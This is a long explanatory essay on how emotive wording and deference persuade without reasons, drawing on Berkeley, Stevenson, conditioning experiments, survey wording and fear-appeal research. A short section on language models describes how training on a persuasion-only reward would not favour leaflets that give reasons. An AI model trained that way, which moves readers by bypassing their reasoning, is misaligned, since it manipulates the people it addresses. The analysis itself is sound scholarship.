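# Persuasion without reasons: how emotive and deferential language moves people, and what it means for AI systems that persuade

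## What it means for words to persuade without giving reasons

Persuasion without reasons is the use of language to change what people believe, feel or do without offering them anything that counts in favour of the change. A frightening word or a respected name can have this effect. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley gave an early and unusually precise account of it in section 20 of the Introduction to *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). Philosophers and psychologists have since argued over the phenomenon and tried to measure it, and it has new practical importance now that companies build AI systems that can write persuasive text.

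Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to add a chemical to its drinking water to protect teeth, and a resident who opposes the plan drafts three leaflets. In the trial leaflet, she reports that 1,000 children drank treated water for three years and another 1,000 drank untreated water. Both groups had the same number of cavities, but 12 in every 100 children on treated water developed stained teeth, compared with 4 in every 100 of the others. (These figures are made up.) In the alarm leaflet, she writes that the council wants to dump toxic filth into the water our children drink. In the expert leaflet, she writes only that the country's leading toxicologists oppose the plan. Any of the three might win a reader's vote, but they would do so in different ways.

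### The view that Berkeley rejected

Berkeley was arguing against what he called a received opinion, that the only purpose of language is to communicate ideas and that every meaningful name stands for an idea. "Idea" then meant roughly whatever a mind has before it when it perceives, remembers or imagines something. Berkeley associated the opinion with John Locke's *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Locke reasoned that people need outward signs for their thoughts because no one else can see them, and that spoken sounds suit this purpose because anyone can make them quickly and in great variety. On his account, a word is an arbitrary mark for an idea in the speaker's mind, and the speaker succeeds when the hearer comes to have that idea too. Locke names three purposes of language: to make one person's ideas known to another, to do so easily and quickly, and to convey knowledge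 of things.

The trial leaflet fits this picture well, but the alarm leaflet does not. If the resident has no distinct idea of what she means by "filth", then by Locke's standard she has only made a noise, even if many readers shudder at it.

It is uncertain whether Locke held the view in so strict a form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Berkeley on meaning*, Lisa Downing and David Hilbert use the customary label "the Lockean theory" and set that question aside, though they mention that Locke made an exception for particles (small connecting words such as "but"). Berkeley had certainly held it. He wrote in his early notebooks that all significant words stand for ideas, and in 1707 he told the Dublin Philosophical Society that nobody should use a sign without a corresponding idea.

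### Passion with the idea left out

By 1710 Berkeley had changed his mind. A word like "triangle" often calls up no particular triangle, and philosophers who assumed that every word must stand for an idea concluded that it stands for an abstract one, a triangle with no particular proportions. Berkeley thought nobody could form such an idea, so he attacked the assumption behind it. He observed that even in strict reasoning, people mostly use words as they use letters in algebra. Each letter marks a quantity, but the person calculating need not think of that quantity at every step. This is a modest departure from Locke, since the letter still stands for a quantity that anyone can substitute back in.

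In section 20 he goes further, writing that communicating ideas is not even the main purpose of language. People also speak to stir a passion, to encourage or discourage an action, or to put someone in a certain frame of mind, and they often succeed without conveying any idea.

Berkeley's explanation has two stages. At first a word calls up an idea, and the idea produces the emotion. A child hears "poison" from a parent who points at a bottle and describes what happens to people who drink from it, and the thought frightens her. After long use, hearing or reading the word brings on the fear directly, and the ideas that once came between are, in his words, "now quite omitted". An adult reading the alarm leaflet may be afraid before she has thought of any illness or dose.

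Habit explains how words can persuade without giving reasons. Downing and Hilbert point to Berkeley's draft of the Introduction, where he discusses the biblical promise of good things that no eye has seen. Believers cannot picture the reward, but they are gradually conditioned to respond to the promise with "diligence and zeal".

Berkeley gives two kinds of case in the published text, one of which is an unspecific threat or promise. A person who hears that he is in danger feels dread without thinking of any particular harm likely to happen to him. Berkeley adds that the person doesn't form an abstract idea of danger either, so we can't explain the dread by saying that the word called up such an idea.

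In the other kind of case, people are persuaded by a name. When a schoolman (a philosopher in the medieval university tradition, in which Aristotle was the great authority) tells Berkeley "Aristotle hath said it", Berkeley thinks the man is inviting him to accept the opinion with "the deference and submission which custom has annexed to that name". Berkeley claims that the effect on people used to yielding to Aristotle is so instant that no idea of the philosopher's person, writings or reputation could have come first. The expert leaflet may work on some readers in the same way, with toxicologists in Aristotle's place.

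Berkeley's evidence for this is introspection, as he asks readers to reflect and see whether they find the same thing in themselves. Many probably will, but introspection cannot show whether an idea passed too quickly to notice. His argument from the speed of the reaction is also weaker than he makes it sound, because Locke too thought that constant use ties sounds to ideas, so closely that a name excites its idea almost as readily as the object would. Both philosophers would therefore expect a reader to flinch at "toxic" instantly, but they differ over whether a thought of illness came before the flinch.

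Locke had also noticed people using words with no ideas behind them. He complains that they constantly say "wisdom", "glory" and "grace" but don't know what to answer when asked what they mean. He considers this negligence and counts it as an abuse of words. Berkeley thinks that speakers often use general names properly without intending them to mark any idea. So the two disagree mainly about whether the practice is a fault.

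Scholars dispute what Berkeley took such words to mean. Several interpreters hold that, for him, the biblical phrase "good thing" is meaningful with no idea attached. Keota Fields argues instead, in *Berkeley on the Meaning of General Terms* (2021), that the hearer perceives the relevant ideas indirectly, much as people see distance by means of light and colour. *Berkeley, the ends of language, and the Principles of Human Knowledge* (2007) suggests that he may have been an early non-cognitivist, roughly someone who holds that certain sentences that look like statements of fact serve some other purpose, such as expressing an attitude. The answer would have mattered to Berkeley, who later defended emotive language as meaningful in his dialogue *Alciphron*. It matters less for persuasion, because whichever theory is right, a promise can move someone who could not say what was promised.

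### An older quarrel over rhetoric

The suspicion that speech can win people over without informing them is much older than Berkeley. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates treats rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking, as a branch of flattery. He gets the orator Gorgias to agree that it produces belief without knowledge, and that before an ignorant crowd a man who knows no medicine can be more convincing than a doctor. Gorgias is rather proud of this. He has talked patients into taking medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not, which is an awkward case for anyone who thinks that such persuasion always does harm. Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, begins severely: to move a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. A chapter later he nevertheless counts emotion among the three means of persuasion, beside argument and the speaker's character, and he thinks character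 may be almost the most effective means a speaker has. But the speaker must earn that trust through what he says, and may not rely on what people thought of him beforehand. By that rule "Aristotle hath said it" has no place in Aristotle's own art. Locke allowed much less. Apart from order and clearness, he wrote, the devices of eloquence serve only to "insinuate wrong ideas, move the passions, and thereby mislead the judgment". (He then compares eloquence to the fair sex, whose charms protect it from criticism, and so ends his attack on figures of speech with one.)

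### Content, reasons and cues

The three leaflets help to separate a message's content from its emotive force, which people in this quarrel tend to mix together. The content is what the author states to be the case, which someone else could reword and check for truth. Nearly all of the trial leaflet is content. The alarm leaflet has some too, since "toxic" implies that the chemical does harm, and a chemist could check whether it does so at the planned dose. "Filth" adds almost nothing to check, but it has emotive force, a tendency to arouse a feeling in hearers beyond anything it describes.

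A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing what the message urges. For example, an increase in stained teeth with no drop in cavities is a reason to vote no. Plenty of content gives no reason. If the resident had added that the chemical would arrive by lorry on Tuesdays, readers could have checked the claim, but it would not have given them a reason to vote either way.

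A cue is a feature of a message or its source that can move people regardless of the quality of the argument. Loaded words, a professor's title and the length of a text can all be cues. Careful, factual writing is full of them too. The word "trial" and a sample of 2,000 children impress even readers who never ask what the researchers measured.

Deference is accepting a claim because of who or what endorses it, without judging the reasons for it. A reader who votes against a plan only because toxicologists oppose it is deferring to them.

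Bypassing, finally, means changing a person's belief or choice in a way that does not depend on whether she has been given good reasons. Suppose one voter reads the trial leaflet, compares the two groups of children and votes against the chemical. She would have voted yes if the trial had found fewer cavities. Her neighbour sees the large number, feels that science has settled the matter and also votes no, but he would have done so whatever the trial had found. The resident gave both voters the same reasons, but only the first responded to them. Nobody can detect bypassing from the leaflet's text alone, because it depends on whether different reasons would have changed the reader's answer.

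Deference may not always bypass reasons, either. If people who study poisons oppose a plan, that may be a decent reason to oppose it, provided the reader has grounds to think that they know the subject and speak honestly. Berkeley's example is more troubling because the name affects the hearer before they have considered any such grounds.

### Two tests

Much of the later evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In one, a matched-wording comparison, researchers keep the stated facts fixed and change only the words or the named source. They might print two versions of the trial leaflet, one saying "add a compound" and the other "dump a chemical", hand them out at random, and ask each reader how she will vote. Because the leaflets are assigned at random, a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the changed words.

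It is hard to change the wording or the author while keeping the facts fixed. "Dump" suggests carelessness, and replacing "compound" with "poison" adds a claim about harm, so a reader who reacts to the new word may be responding sensibly to content. Changing the author raises a similar problem. A leaflet signed by a toxicologist and one signed by a shopkeeper can make identical statements about the water, but the signature gives the reader different grounds for trusting them. The comparison can therefore show that wording or a name moved people, and how far on average, but it cannot show by itself that the effect bypassed their reasons. The experiment may also find no effect if "dump" frightens half the readers into voting no and irritates the other half into voting yes, because the two responses cancel out in the average.

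In an argument-quality comparison, researchers give some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion, to see whether quality makes a difference. One group would get the results from 2,000 children. The other would get a story, of the same length and tone, about a family who caught more colds after moving to a town with treated water. If the strong version wins more votes, at least some readers were responding to the argument.

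A finding of no difference is much harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody weighed the arguments, or perhaps people weighed them but missed the flaw in the story about colds, in which case they still reasoned, though poorly. Also, researchers who classify arguments as strong or weak by asking a panel which ones it finds convincing have measured only how convincing the arguments are, and a bad argument can be convincing.

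The tests are more informative in combination. Imagine four leaflets, each with a strong or a weak argument and signed by a resident or a toxicologist (the numbers are again invented). When the resident signs, the strong argument brings 60% of readers to vote no and the weak one 40%. When the toxicologist signs, the figures are 62% and 58%. The toxicologist's title adds 2 points to the strong argument and 18 to the weak one, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4. We would expect this pattern if people check an argument less closely when an expert has signed it. But a reader might reply that she was right to check less closely, because experts seldom sign bad arguments.

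### Language models

The resident could also ask a language model, the kind of system that chatbots run on, to write her leaflets. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. They usually then train it further to shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. One tool for this is a reward model, which they train to predict a score. The score might measure how much a person would approve of an answer, or how far the answer would move a reader's opinion. Developers then pick the answers with the highest predicted scores, or adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

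If the score measures only how much readers change their opinions, and the alarm leaflet changes them as much as the trial leaflet does, an accurate reward model would give both leaflets the same score. Training on that score would then not push the language model towards the leaflet that gives reasons.

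## How a word comes to carry a feeling

Berkeley thought that long use could attach a passion directly to a word, but in section 20 he didn't say whether the passion then becomes part of the word's meaning. In *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards distinguished two uses of words. In symbolic use people state things, and in emotive use they express feelings and attitudes or try to excite them in others. "The height of the Eiffel Tower is 900 feet" is a statement, while "Hurrah!" is not, and they thought "Poetry is a spirit" probably wasn't either. They suggested asking whether the words are true or false in the strict scientific sense. If that question is clearly irrelevant, the use is emotive.

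They knew that most sentences do both jobs. A poet may write lines that could be true or false but care only about the attitudes they arouse. They took their most extreme position on the word "good". A person who says "this is red" likens the thing to other red things. They argued that "this is good", in the sense that interests moral philosophers, adds no such information and only expresses the speaker's attitude and perhaps evokes it in others.

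### Stevenson's causal theory

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave a causal explanation of why some words excite feeling so much better than others. He first separated a word's meaning from the speaker's purpose. A man who tells a visiting neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be giving his news, hinting that the neighbour should leave, or asking for sympathy. If each purpose counted as a different meaning, the sentence's meaning would change with every conversation, and the term "meaning" would be useless.

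Stevenson calls emotive force "emotive meaning". He defines it as a word's tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to produce feelings in people or to result from them, and he describes it as "the immediate aura of feeling which hovers about a word". A word can have this tendency even when it isn't producing or expressing any feeling, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. So "poison" can have emotive force even if a pharmacist reads it fifty times a day and feels nothing.

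A feeling can be so firmly attached to a word that hearers misread a speaker who doesn't mean to arouse it. In Stevenson's example, a man calls Miss Jones, aged 59, an "old maid" in front of other people. He means only to describe her, but she thinks he is encouraging the others to despise her. He could have conveyed the same facts with less offence by saying "elderly spinster". That phrase might offend almost as much today, which supports the point about history.

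Stevenson's larger subject was moral language. He thought that people who call stealing wrong are mainly trying to change attitudes to stealing, and that earlier philosophers had mistaken this for a report about attitudes. In his view, the emotive force of moral words usually just prompts people to exchange reasons, and the reasons do more to settle the argument. He thought rational methods ran out only when two people agreed on all the facts and still disagreed, because one was sympathetic to the poor and the other cold. One of them may still move the other by describing poverty vividly, and Stevenson did not look down on that.

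### Persuasive definitions

If a word's feeling comes from its history, that feeling may persist for a while after someone changes what the word describes. In 1938 Stevenson called definitions that exploit this "persuasive definitions". He imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, so they said the word in an admiring tone. In time the word aroused admiration by itself, because it recalled the smiles and gestures that usually went with it. Speakers then began to use it as a compliment for people who had only some of the qualities. After many such compliments, people were no longer sure whether a cultured person had to know about the arts.

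Then a man who cares little for reading but greatly values imagination announces that the *real* meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Nobody has used the word in exactly that sense before, but it has become vague enough for the change to seem natural, and his listeners still admire whatever they call culture. If they accept the definition, they will admire sensitive people more and well-read people less, though he has given them no evidence that sensitivity is worth more than reading. The change is also likely to last, because they will repeat it whenever they use the word.

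Stevenson noticed that the words "real" and "true" often signal such definitions. He quotes an Aldous Huxley character who complains that in brewers' trade papers, true temperance means a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. The resident with the leaflets could do the same with "pure". Suppose her neighbours have always called water pure when it was safe and clean, and she writes that truly pure water has nothing added. Anyone who agrees must stop calling the treated water pure and will probably like it less, despite having learned nothing new about it.

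The resident hasn't necessarily cheated by changing the meaning of "pure". Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, gives the example of Gandhi's definition of a victory as one after which the defeated do not hate the victor. This redefines a word of praise, but few people would object, because a listener can see what Gandhi is doing and roughly how he would argue for it. Aberdein proposes that a persuasive definition is legitimate when the speaker makes clear which theory it depends on and uses that theory to justify the new sense. An aphorism needs little defence, but a speaker who rests a whole argument on the new sense must defend it much more fully. By this standard, the resident should say that she is changing the meaning of "pure" and explain why additives matter even when they are harmless.

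It can also be hard to tell who is doing the persuading. In another of Stevenson's examples, A says that a mutual friend lacks culture, since he has little education and makes few literary references, and B answers that the friend's imagination and originality make him deeply cultured. Stevenson treats B as the one giving a persuasive definition. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition* argues that A uses the traditional definition to exclude the friend just as B uses a new one to include him. This seems right, because long use makes A's definition familiar but doesn't show that only people who know books deserve the admiration that "cultured" expresses.

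### Tests for expressive words

Stevenson's theory applies to any word with an aura of feeling. The linguist Christopher Potts, in *The expressive dimension* (2007), concentrates on words such as "damn" and "bastard", which have an immediate effect even though speakers struggle to say what the words mean. He proposes several marks for recognising such expressive words. For example, one resident might say to another about a local councillor, "That bastard Harris voted for the plan."

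If the speaker leaves out "bastard", she reports the same vote. LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning*, a textbook chapter, lists this independence from descriptive meaning among its tests for expressive meaning. It gives pairs such as "horse" and "nag", or "alcohol" and "booze", which can refer to the same things but express different attitudes. The insult is also hard to deny. A listener who replies "That's not true" denies only that Harris voted for the plan. To object to the insult, she has to change the subject and say something like "Don't call him that".

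An insult still applies when the rest of the sentence is hypothetical. Someone who says "If that bastard Harris votes for the plan, we'll lose" leaves open how Harris will vote but has already insulted him. Repetition can also strengthen the feeling, whereas reporting the vote twice is just tedious. Someone who complains that the damn councillor never read the damn report sounds angrier with each "damn".

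Finally, expressive words are hard to paraphrase. Potts observes that speakers are never fully satisfied when they paraphrase one in neutral terms. Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, compares "John is a damn bad lawyer" with "John is a very bad lawyer". The second sentence rates John about as low but loses the exasperation.

Some of the tests are better than others. Uli Sauerland notes in *Beyond unpluggability* that Potts came to accept exceptions to the rule that the attitude always belongs to the speaker. If someone says, "The mayor shouted that she would never share a platform with that bastard Harris", we may well take the opinion to be the mayor's. People can also deny an epithet in the normal way when it is the main claim, as when someone answers "Harris is a bastard" with "No, he isn't". *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) points out that people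 also find "the" and "but" hard to paraphrase, though neither expresses a feeling, so difficulty of paraphrase alone is weak evidence that a word is expressive.

Most of the words in the alarm leaflet would fail these tests. A council chemist can deny exactly what the resident wrote by answering "No, it isn't toxic." Persuasive writers mostly use words like "toxic", which combine description and feeling, so "bastard" is a clear example but not a typical one.

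### Learning to like or dislike a word

Stevenson attributed a word's emotive force to its history but did not test how that history has its effect. Psychologists tried to reproduce such a history on a small scale. For *Meaning Established by Classical Conditioning* (1957), Carolyn and Arthur Staats showed students nonsense syllables on a screen and read out an ordinary word after each, which the students repeated aloud. One syllable always came before a pleasant word and another before an unpleasant one, but the word changed each time, so the students could not simply learn that a syllable stood for "gift" or "thief". Afterwards, they rated the syllable paired with pleasant words as more pleasant than the other.

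The Staatses then tested words that people already knew. In *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning* (1958), they paired "Dutch" with pleasant words and "Swedish" with unpleasant ones for some students, and reversed the pairings for others. Students rated each nationality more favorably if they had heard it with pleasant words. The same happened with the men's names Tom and Bill. Only the accompanying words differed between the groups, so the names themselves cannot explain the result. Psychologists now call this evaluative conditioning, a change in how much people like something after it has appeared with pleasant or unpleasant things.

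The students may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. A student who notices that "Dutch" keeps appearing with nice words can guess which answer the experimenters want when they ask how she feels about "Dutch". The Staatses asked participants what they had thought about the experiment and left out those who reported the pattern. Monte Page, in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment* (1969), questioned participants much more thoroughly and found the effect among those who had noticed both the pattern and its purpose. The Staatses' short question at the end had probably missed many such participants.

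Later research supported evaluative conditioning despite the criticism, but gave less support to the claim that it happens unnoticed. In *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (2010), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 studies, covering pictures and other materials as well as words, and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. If people's ratings of a name had a standard deviation of two points, an effect of that size would move the average by about one point. The effect was larger when participants were more aware of the pairings, and larger on direct ratings than on indirect measures such as reaction times. It was also larger right after the pairings than after participants had seen the item repeatedly by itself, so a feeling acquired in a laboratory can fade.

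The best-known evidence for learning without awareness came from Michael Olson and Russell Fazio's *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning* (2001). Participants watched for a particular target in a rapid stream of words and pictures. Among the other items, one cartoon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Participants who seemed not to have noticed the pairings still preferred the character shown with the pleasant items.

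Tal Moran and colleagues repeated the study with 1,478 adults in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021), after preregistering their analysis. They found a small effect when they used the original rule to exclude participants who had noticed the pairings, but no effect with any of three other rules. In 2022 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the original rule was too unreliable to show that the remaining participants had been unaware of the pairings. People may still be able to learn to like something from pairings they never noticed, but this experiment does not establish that they can.

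The awareness results are compatible with Berkeley's account. He thought that the idea behind a word drops out only after long use, and he never claimed that the habit forms without thought. A child who learns to fear "poison" from a parent's warning has noticed the connection between the word and the danger. The results count against a stronger theory, on which repetition alone is enough to form the habit.

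### Links or beliefs

Psychologists also disagree about what people learn from a pairing. On an associative account, two things that occur together become linked in memory, whatever the learner thinks about their relation. On a propositional account, the learner forms a belief about how they are related, such as "this causes that", and the liking follows from the belief. The accounts make different predictions when something appears with a bad thing because it prevents that bad thing.

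Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan tried this in *The Effect of Object–Valence Relations on Automatic Evaluation* (2013). Some of their imaginary creatures started a pleasant or an unpleasant sound, and others stopped one. When asked directly, participants preferred the creatures that stopped the unpleasant sound to those that stopped the pleasant one, which fits the view that people evaluate things by what they believe about them. On a speeded sorting task, participants instead favored the creatures that stopped the pleasant sound, in line with the sounds the creatures had appeared with.

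The second result fits an associative account, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A participant might believe both that the creature appeared with a horrible noise and that it stopped the noise, and remember the simpler belief more easily under time pressure. If the pattern extends to leaflets, people who read "There is no poison in your water" in a council leaflet could believe it and still feel slightly worse about the water.

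### Whether the idea drops out

Berkeley's own claim is about what happens once the habit has formed. Researchers can test it by changing the idea and seeing whether the feeling changes too. Frank Baeyens and colleagues did something close to this in *The Content of Learning in Human Evaluative Conditioning* (1992). They paired neutral faces with liked or disliked ones, and later gave participants new information about the liked and disliked people. Participants' feelings about the neutral faces shifted accordingly, although they had learned nothing new about those faces. Apparently, the feeling still depended on some thought, conscious or not, of the other person.

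The outcome may depend on how varied the pairings were. Steven Sweldens, Stijn van Osselaer and Chris Janiszewski found in *Evaluative Conditioning Procedures and the Resilience of Conditioned Brand Attitudes* (2010) that liking for a brand survived such changes when the brand had appeared at the same time as many different pleasant images. Liking was more fragile when a single image had been repeated. A word like "filth" resembles the varied case, since people meet it in many nasty contexts and the feeling doesn't depend on any one of them. If the finding extends from brands to words, Berkeley's story is more plausible for old, common words than for a newly learned syllable.

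Robert Zajonc's *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), subtitled "Preferences need no inferences", began a broader argument about whether feeling needs thought. Zajonc relied partly on an experiment with William Kunst-Wilson in which people saw irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each. Later they saw each one beside a new octagon. They picked out the old one 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time. Zajonc concluded that liking can come before recognition and need not depend on it.

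Richard Lazarus replied in *Thoughts on the Relations Between Emotion and Cognition* (1982) that emotion always requires appraisal, an evaluation of what a situation means for one's own wellbeing. Appraisal need not be slow, deliberate or conscious. He also doubted that a mild preference for an octagon was an emotion. Much of the disagreement was about how much processing in the brain should count as cognition, which more experiments on such preferences could not settle.

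Lazarus's position conflicts with Berkeley's less than it seems to. If a reader's brain rapidly and unconsciously classifies "toxic" as a threat to her children, Lazarus can call that an appraisal, and Berkeley can still say that no idea came before her mind. Lazarus himself had produced some of the more relevant evidence. In *Autonomic Discrimination Without Awareness* (1951), he and Robert McCleary gave people electric shocks with certain nonsense syllables, then flashed the syllables too briefly to read reliably. People sweated more at the syllables they had learned to associate with shock, even on trials where they named the wrong one. However, they may still have recognized a letter or two of the syllables they misnamed.

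For familiar words, the main evidence comes from affective priming, a method Fazio and colleagues introduced in *On the Automatic Activation of Attitudes* (1986). A participant sees a word for something she likes or dislikes, then an adjective such as "appealing" or "disgusting", and presses a key to say whether the adjective is good or bad. When the adjective came 300 milliseconds after the start of the first word, people responded faster if the two matched in feeling, at least for things they had strong attitudes about. When it came after a second, this advantage disappeared. The evaluation was probably automatic, because people who were deliberately working out their opinion of the first word should have done better with more time.

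People who evaluate a word quickly may still be relying on its meaning, and they may press a key quickly without feeling much. *Parts Outweigh the Whole (Word) in Unconscious Analysis of Meaning* (Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald, 2000) illustrates both problems. Participants repeatedly classified visible words such as "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant. When the experimenters later flashed "smile" too briefly to see, it acted as an unpleasant word, apparently because it shares letters with the other two. The meaning of "smile" played no part, which goes further than Berkeley's claim. But participants had probably learned to connect fragments of words with the "unpleasant" key, so the result gives little reason to think that "smile" made them sad.

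Berkeley was probably right that a familiar word can start an evaluation before the reader has deliberated, and without any thought she could report. It is much less certain that the word's meaning has played no part by then, because reading a word may activate much of what she knows about it in the same fraction of a second. The priming experiments also measure small differences in how fast people press a key. Nobody has used this method to show that a word can produce the dread Berkeley described without any thought of harm contributing to it.

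## How far emotive wording changes opinions and behaviour

A word can prompt people to judge something as good or bad within a fraction of a second without changing how they vote. The clearest evidence on whether wording changes opinions comes from surveys that compare answers to matched questions with different wording.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

In the General Social Survey, researchers ask Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Since 1984 they have randomly varied the names of these problems. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Tom Smith reported the largest difference. In the 1985 survey, 64.7% of people who heard "assistance to the poor" said the country was spending too little, but only 19.3% of those who heard "welfare" did. Other organisations had asked similar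 questions since 1968, and across all the surveys he found, support averaged 39 points higher for helping "the poor" than for "welfare".

The gap has lasted. In *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (2006), Smith combined 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents and found that it averaged 43.7 points, ranging from 38 to 47 in individual years.

However, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not describe the same spending. "Welfare" refers to existing programmes, while "assistance to the poor" could mean any way the government might help them. Someone who thinks welfare offices waste money could consistently want more help for poor people and less money for welfare.

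Smith found some evidence that people did think this way. In most years, those who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to complain that their own taxes were too high. Those who opposed more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to complain. He concluded that "welfare" brings to mind waste, and perhaps bureaucracy, much more than "the poor" does.

He also considered whether "welfare" was a code word for race. Answers to both questions correlated about equally strongly with racial attitudes, so he rejected this explanation of the gap. He seems to have rejected it too quickly, because a stereotype about welfare recipients that nearly everyone shared could lower support overall without changing the correlation with racial attitudes.

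In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Kenneth Rasinski considered two theories of how wording affects answers. In the first, loaded words push people towards an answer, and should most strongly affect those with little education or no settled political views. In the second, new words change what people think the question is about, which can happen to anyone. The results did not fit the first theory well. In 1984, more people said the country spent too little when asked about "solving the problems of big cities" than when asked about "assistance to big cities". The difference was 33 points among people who had been to college and 19 among those who hadn't finished high school. But when the question was about welfare in 1986, the difference due to wording was 34 points among college-educated people and 47 among high school graduates. Rasinski favoured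 the second theory, but acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of what respondents were thinking.

Other items in the survey support him. In Smith's combined data, answers differed by less than one point when interviewers said "the military, armaments, and defense" instead of "national defense", although "armaments" sounds grimmer. "Foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries" also got nearly identical answers. Apart from welfare, the big differences came from phrases that made different claims. "Solving the problems of the big cities" implies success, and it did 26 points better than "assistance to big cities". "Halting the rising crime rate" implies that crime is rising, and it did 10 points better than "law enforcement". Its advantage shrank after 1994, when crime was falling. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed that the claim was false.

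In June 2024 the pollster YouGov ran a test that came closer to changing only the word. It asked 1,105 American adults about the people who receive government benefits, how well the government runs the programmes, and whether various groups get too much or too little. Half saw "government welfare" throughout and half saw "government assistance". YouGov found no significant difference between their answers. With about 550 people in each half, the poll could have missed an effect of a few points, but it would be very unlikely to miss one of 40. Perhaps "welfare" sounds less negative than it did in the 1980s, or "government assistance" has come to sound as negative. A simpler explanation is that both versions were clearly about the same programmes, and neither asked about "the poor" instead.

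Yet wording can matter even when two questions are logically equivalent. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 54% of Americans thought the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% thought it should not allow them. The gap may arise because "forbid" sounds harsh, but Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed another explanation in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986). People who don't care much either way tend to answer no to both questions, because they take both verbs to mean doing something about the speeches. On this account, the harshness of "forbid" need not contribute to the 21-point gap.

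### Fear

Researchers have studied frightening messages far more than frightening words. A fear appeal usually has the form "do what we recommend or something terrible will happen", as *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes it. The threat is part of the message's content, and if it is true, it is also a reason to comply. A picture of a diseased lung, for example, both frightens a smoker and gives them some evidence about smoking. Most fear experiments therefore cannot isolate the effect of the fright.

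Fear does not always have the intended effect. Some early researchers proposed an inverted U, in which moderate fear persuades best and strong fear puts people off. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte offered a different explanation, the extended parallel process model. According to Witte, a person who receives a frightening message first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems minor or remote, she stops paying attention. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges what Witte calls efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out.

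Her response depends on the second judgement. If she thinks she can avert the harm, she tries to control the danger, normally by following the advice. Otherwise she tries to control her fear. She may avoid the subject, deny the risk or get angry with whoever frightened her. Suppose the alarm leaflet convinces a voter that the chemical will hurt her children. If she expects a close result, she will probably vote. If she believes the council will add the chemical whatever the result, she may find it more comfortable to decide that the resident is a crank.

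Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the largest review of the evidence, combined 248 independent samples from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. On measures of attitude, intention and behaviour, people who received a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who received a less frightening message or none. The average person in the fear groups therefore scored higher than about 61% of people in the comparison groups. This effect is modest, but it would be useful to a health department that reaches millions of people.

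The average effect was about twice as large when the message offered a remedy by telling people that they could protect themselves, which fits Witte's model. But messages without a remedy still worked to some extent, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired, so the model's warning about hopeless audiences may be too strong. The comparison between messages with and without a remedy is also a comparison between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Even if the remedy did make the difference, people may have been responding to the news that a remedy existed, which is a good reason to act.

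Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had come to a gloomier conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013). In experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did, they found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Accepting only such experiments is the right way to test Witte's model, but so few qualified that the result is fragile. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the continuing argument among researchers and health organisations. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

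Researchers seldom measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

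A frightening message can also change beliefs that its author did not mean to change. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures made parents more inclined to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps seeing sick children makes parents more likely to believe any claim about a danger to children, even a false one.

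### Moral outrage and sharing

On social media, researchers can observe how people respond to emotive language without asking them. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady, Julian Wills and colleagues collected Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted the words in each message that appeared on a list of "moral-emotional" words, which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Justin Hendrix's *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (2021) gives "evil", "shame" and "punish" as examples. After allowing for factors such as the author's number of followers, Brady and colleagues found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

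The percentages compound. If a message with no moral-emotional words would get 100 retweets, the model predicts 120 for a similar message with one such word and about 173 with three.

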